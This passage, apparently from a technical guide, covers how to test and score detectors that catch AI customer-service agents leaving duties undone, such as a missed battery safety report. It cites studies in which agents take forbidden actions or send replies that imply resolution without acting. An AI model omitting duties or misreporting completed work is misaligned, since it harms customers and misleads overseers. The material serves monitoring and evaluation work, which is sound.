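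Confirmation takes time and patience because customers have to answer questions about matters they consider obvious. Some will give up or agree without reading. Simulated customers in the study by Xie and colleagues sometimes let an agent's wrong assumption stand, and real ones surely do the same. Confirmation also covers only what appears on the list. If the agent ignores the remark about the charger, its summary won't mention the charger either, and the customer may not notice the omission.

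Alternatively, the operator can leave the conversation open, have people review a sample, and ask customers at the end whether anything remains undone. This keeps the exchange natural and can reveal duties that nobody thought to list. However, it requires people to read customers' private messages, finds most omissions only after the conversation has ended, and needs a large sample to catch rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a missed duty, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding one, assuming they recognise the omission when they see it. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours.

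For a shop, the choice can depend on the duty. Purchases, cancellations and other actions that cost money justify asking the customer to confirm, because a wrong guess is expensive and the question is short. Confirmation does not suit signs of danger, because a customer who mentions a hot charger may not know there is anything to confirm. For these, the shop could have a model check every conversation for a few named hazards, with a low threshold, and send possible cases to a person. If the model flags one message in 200 and the shop receives 20,000 messages a day, that person has 100 cases to read daily, most of them false alarms about warm chargers.

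## Testing an omission detector

The person who reads 100 flagged messages a day can count the false alarms, but not the hot chargers that the model missed. Counting the misses requires sessions in which somebody already knows what is missing. Software engineers create such cases with mutation testing, a method from the 1970s in which they plant one small fault in a working program and see whether their tests catch it. *Fault Localization for Java Programs using Probabilistic Program Dependence Graph* (2012) includes removing function calls among these faults.

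*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applied the method to groups of agents, making 1,084 changes to ten workflows. One kind of change removes the link through which an agent hands questions to a specialist, so those questions never reach the specialist, although most other requests still work. The best of three ordinary test suites caught 71.7% of the changes by comparing the agents' tool calls and handoffs before and after each change. The study evaluated test suites, but an operator can plant faults in the same way to test a detector that reads traces.

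### Planting one omission

For the laptop's safety report, the test could go as follows.

1. Choose sessions in which receipts show that the agent fulfilled every duty. The researchers behind *Aegis* (2025) plant faults only in tasks that their agents solve correctly under fixed settings, so that any later failure comes from the planted fault.
2. Rerun a session in a copy of the shop's systems and prevent the report. One way is to remove the clause on dangerous products from the agent's instructions but leave it in the detector's policy. Switching off the reporting tool would create a different case, because the agent would try to file the report and fail.
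3. Let the agent finish the session from there, so that its later messages fit what it did.
4. After the deadline, search the copy of the safety team's register. Discard the case if the register contains a report on this laptop or if an exception applies. This check can reject many cases, as Fox and colleagues found when they deleted facts from clinical notes.
5. Pair the session with its complete twin, in which the agent filed the report, and run the detector on both. If it raises the same alarm on both, the omission didn't cause the alarm.

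*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) builds a similar test around a simulated refund desk. A script handles each case correctly, and software then changes one step. For example, the changed run might skip the eligibility check before a refund, or stop before taking any action for the customer. The software replays the changed calls in a fresh simulation, so every tool result comes from the simulated system. The refund tool is designed to accept refunds without an eligibility check, because otherwise no test run could contain a completed refund with a skipped check.

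In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one step of a run and had a language model write the rest. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. Human reviewers of a sample of 500 agreed with the recorded position of the fault in 94.5% of cases. The method is fast, but a model may write tool results that the real system would never return.

### Why deleting a log line is a different test

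Deleting the line that records the safety report from a complete trace would be quicker, but it wouldn't create an omission, because the report would still be in the safety team's register. The test would then count a miss against a detector that searched the register and correctly raised no alarm, and give credit to one that read only the log and raised a false alarm.

Deleting a call from the trace also leaves clues. The agent may still quote the report number to the customer, or the call numbers may jump from 16 to 18. A language model could flag the trace because of such a clue, yet miss a real omission in which the agent never mentions a report.

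Replaying a run can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the refund was for the wrong amount but the closing message gave the right one, because the software had kept the original message. When a language model ran the refund desk instead of the script, all 20 of its refund messages stated the amount it had actually refunded.

Deleting a line from a log is still a good way to test how a detector handles incomplete logs, as long as the case is labeled correctly. The table lists this case with others that the test set should include.

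| Case | How to create it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Prevent the report | Violated once 24 hours have passed |
| Complete twin | Let the agent file the report | Fulfilled |
| Rightful inaction | Change the chat so that the battery is in a phone from another shop | No report due |
| Failed call | Make the safety form return an error | Unfulfilled, with a failed attempt on record |
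| Late completion | Hold the report back for 26 hours | Violated at 24 hours, then performed late |
| Lost log entry | Let the agent file the report, then delete the log line | Fulfilled if the detector can search the register, otherwise unknown |

The set covers all five situations that can leave the same gap in a log once it also includes a case in which an employee files the report.

### Scoring the detector

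Four measures describe most of what an operator needs to know:

- **Recall** is the number of real omissions that the detector reports, divided by the number of real omissions.
- **Precision** is the number of correct reports, divided by the number of reports.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of sessions with nothing missing in which the detector reports an omission.
- **Time to detection** is the time between the moment the action became overdue and the alarm.

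Recall means little without the false-alarm rate. One small model in Mohammadi's test flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also all 100 complete ones. Another judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's closing message. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of four kinds of fault, none of which changed the closing message. The judge therefore received identical text for a faulty run and its complete twin, and flagged both equally often. Subtracting the share of flagged twins from the share of flagged faulty runs gives zero, so the judge could not detect these faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 complete ones.

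Scores can also change when the detector's prompt and input stay the same. When Mohammadi reran the judge of closing messages on a newer version of the model-serving software, its recall on those four kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%. It makes sense to repeat the test after every software update.

A session can contain several omissions, so the operator also has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose an agent leaves out the safety report and a recycling label, and the detector flags a missing safety report and a missing address check. It has found one of the two omissions, so its recall is 50%. One of its two flags is correct, so its precision is also 50%. It has correctly identified the session as containing an omission but hasn't listed the exact set of missing actions.

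If a person reads every flagged session, it is enough to score the detector on which sessions it flags. If the software instead sends the agent a list of missed actions, finding the whole set matters more, because the agent may fix only what is on the list. Feng and colleagues sent a coding agent the lists from six models. Models with higher recall on individual obligations tended to produce larger gains in secure code, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

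An alarm's timing can show that it was right only by luck. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on coding agents that took forbidden actions. A set of 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but only 23% of those alarms came between the first forbidden step and three steps later, which was no better than random timing. More than three quarters came before the agent had done anything wrong. Timely alarms covered about 20% of all bad runs (0.86 × 0.23).

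In the laptop example, an alarm before the customer mentions the battery would also be accidental. An alarm between her message and the deadline is an early warning, and the operator can record how much time remained before the deadline. Average time to detection covers only the omissions that the detector found, so it should be reported with the detector's recall.

### How many alarms are right

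Precision depends on how common omissions are, so a detector that does well on a benchmark can still produce mostly false alarms in use. ObligationGuard, the detector by Feng and colleagues, flagged 85.83% of runs with an omission and wrongly flagged 10.83% of runs without one. If those rates held across 10,000 sessions, the results would be as follows.

| | Omissions in 2% of sessions | Omissions in 20% of sessions |
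|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an omission | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 172 | 1,717 |
| Missed | 28 | 283 |
| Sessions without an omission | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,061 | 866 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 66% |

Half of the runs in the benchmark contain an omission, and 89% of the runs the detector flagged had one. The 83% precision that Feng and colleagues report covers only individual obligations in the incomplete runs, so false alarms on complete runs don't affect it.

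With omissions in 2% of sessions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.75% for half of the alarms to be correct. The detector still saves work. At five minutes per session, a person could check all 1,233 alarms in about 103 hours and confirm 172 omissions, while reading all 10,000 sessions would take 833 hours.

The false-alarm rate of 10.83% comes from 13 false alarms in 120 complete runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Across that range, if 2% of sessions had omissions, between 9% and 21% of alarms would be correct. The 172 alarms counted as correct include any that flagged the right session but named the wrong action.

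Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 complete runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of sessions were faulty, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

### Planted omissions and real ones

Detectors may find planted omissions more easily than real ones. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught 44 of 50 runs in which the software had made the agent stop early. When a language model ran the refund desk, 13 of its 60 runs stopped too early, and the judge caught only six of them. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the runs with planted faults. Thirteen is a small sample, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the gap between 88% and 46% is large.

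A detector can also overfit to its test set. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote programs that check whether an agent has finished its work, and repaired them using deliberately damaged work. The repaired programs accepted none of 209 damaged examples. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage without changing the programs, the programs accepted 23.3% of the new examples. An operator should therefore reserve some kinds of omission for the final test.

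### Estimating the omission rate from a random sample

Planted omissions can't show how often the agent leaves something out in normal use. Incident reports can't either, because a customer will complain about a missing refund but will probably never learn of a missing safety report. Reviews triggered by tool calls cover only some sessions. If a shop reviews 500 sessions with a refused refund and finds ten omissions, the 2% rate applies only to that kind of session, and the rate in other sessions could be much higher or lower.

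Hospitals have a similar problem. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review that found that voluntary incident reports capture about 4% of the harmful events that staff find by searching patient records for warning signs, such as an abnormal laboratory value. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 20 randomly selected records every month for four years at a Swedish university hospital (*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*), so a record could be included even if nobody had reported a problem.

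The shop can likewise draw sessions at random each month. It should draw them from the chat service's list of all sessions, because the agent's own log may lack sessions that crashed or contained no tool calls.

Suppose reviewers read 300 random sessions and find no omission. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 sessions without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

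p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues give surgeons a shortcut for this calculation: divide 3 by the number of cases. The result is only an upper limit, because a sample of 300 will often miss a rarer omission.

The calculation assumes that reviewers would have noticed any omission. If they notice only half, the chance of finding an omission in each session falls from p to p/2. The chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − p/2)³⁰⁰, and the limit doubles to about 2%. Getting back to 1% would take 600 sessions. Epidemiologists make the same correction for tests that miss some infections, as in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*.

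Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. At that detection rate, 300 sessions in which reviewers found no omissions would give a limit of 3% to 4%. The shop can measure its own reviewers' detection rate by adding sessions with planted omissions to the sample without telling them which ones they are.

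Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions also gives a minimum for the detector's recall in normal use. In the example with omissions in 2% of sessions, the detector leaves 8,767 sessions unflagged. If careful reviewers find no omissions in 300 of these, then probably at most about 1% of the 8,767, or 88 sessions, contain one. Since the detector correctly flagged 172 sessions, its recall for sessions is probably at least 172 / (172 + 88), or 66%. The true figure is 86%, and a larger sample would bring the minimum closer to it.

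### Signs of a failing detector

A week without alarms can mean that the agent omitted nothing or that the detector is broken. Running a planted omission through the live detector every week would distinguish the two, provided that the test fails when the detector does. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports checking the tests for an agent-control system by disabling five of the system's mechanisms one at a time. Between two and 15 of the 43 tests failed each time. The shop could likewise briefly switch off the part of the detector that reads chat messages and confirm that the weekly test fails.

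If a detector raises no alarms after a policy change, it may still be using the old policy. Suppose the shop starts requiring safety reports for hot chargers on 1 May. The agent will probably miss some reports until its instructions are updated, so a working detector should raise some alarms in May. To test the detector, the shop can compare the policy version in the obligation records with the current one, and plant a case with a missing report on 1 May to see whether the detector flags it.

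If alarms occur only in sessions with many tool calls, the detector may be running only when the agent makes a call. It would then miss the sessions where the agent did least. Another possible explanation is that longer sessions contain more omissions, since they often involve more duties. Testers can check which explanation is right by planting an omission in a session with no tool calls.

The third sign is an obligation that never opens. A response rule that can't recognise its trigger passes every session. Engineers who verify hardware call this a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes earlier researchers who found that typically 20% of rules passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that those passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the environment.

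Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this weakness in agent software that had already passed review and shipped. One check looked for invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of real ones, so it never examined an invented citation to an unfamiliar series of law reports.

To find such rules, the shop can compare the number of times each obligation opened in a month with an independent record. If the warehouse found 40 swollen batteries and the safety-report obligation never opened, the detector isn't recognising the trigger. For a rare hazard, a count of zero may be correct, so the shop should plant a chat message that mentions the hazard and check that the obligation opens.
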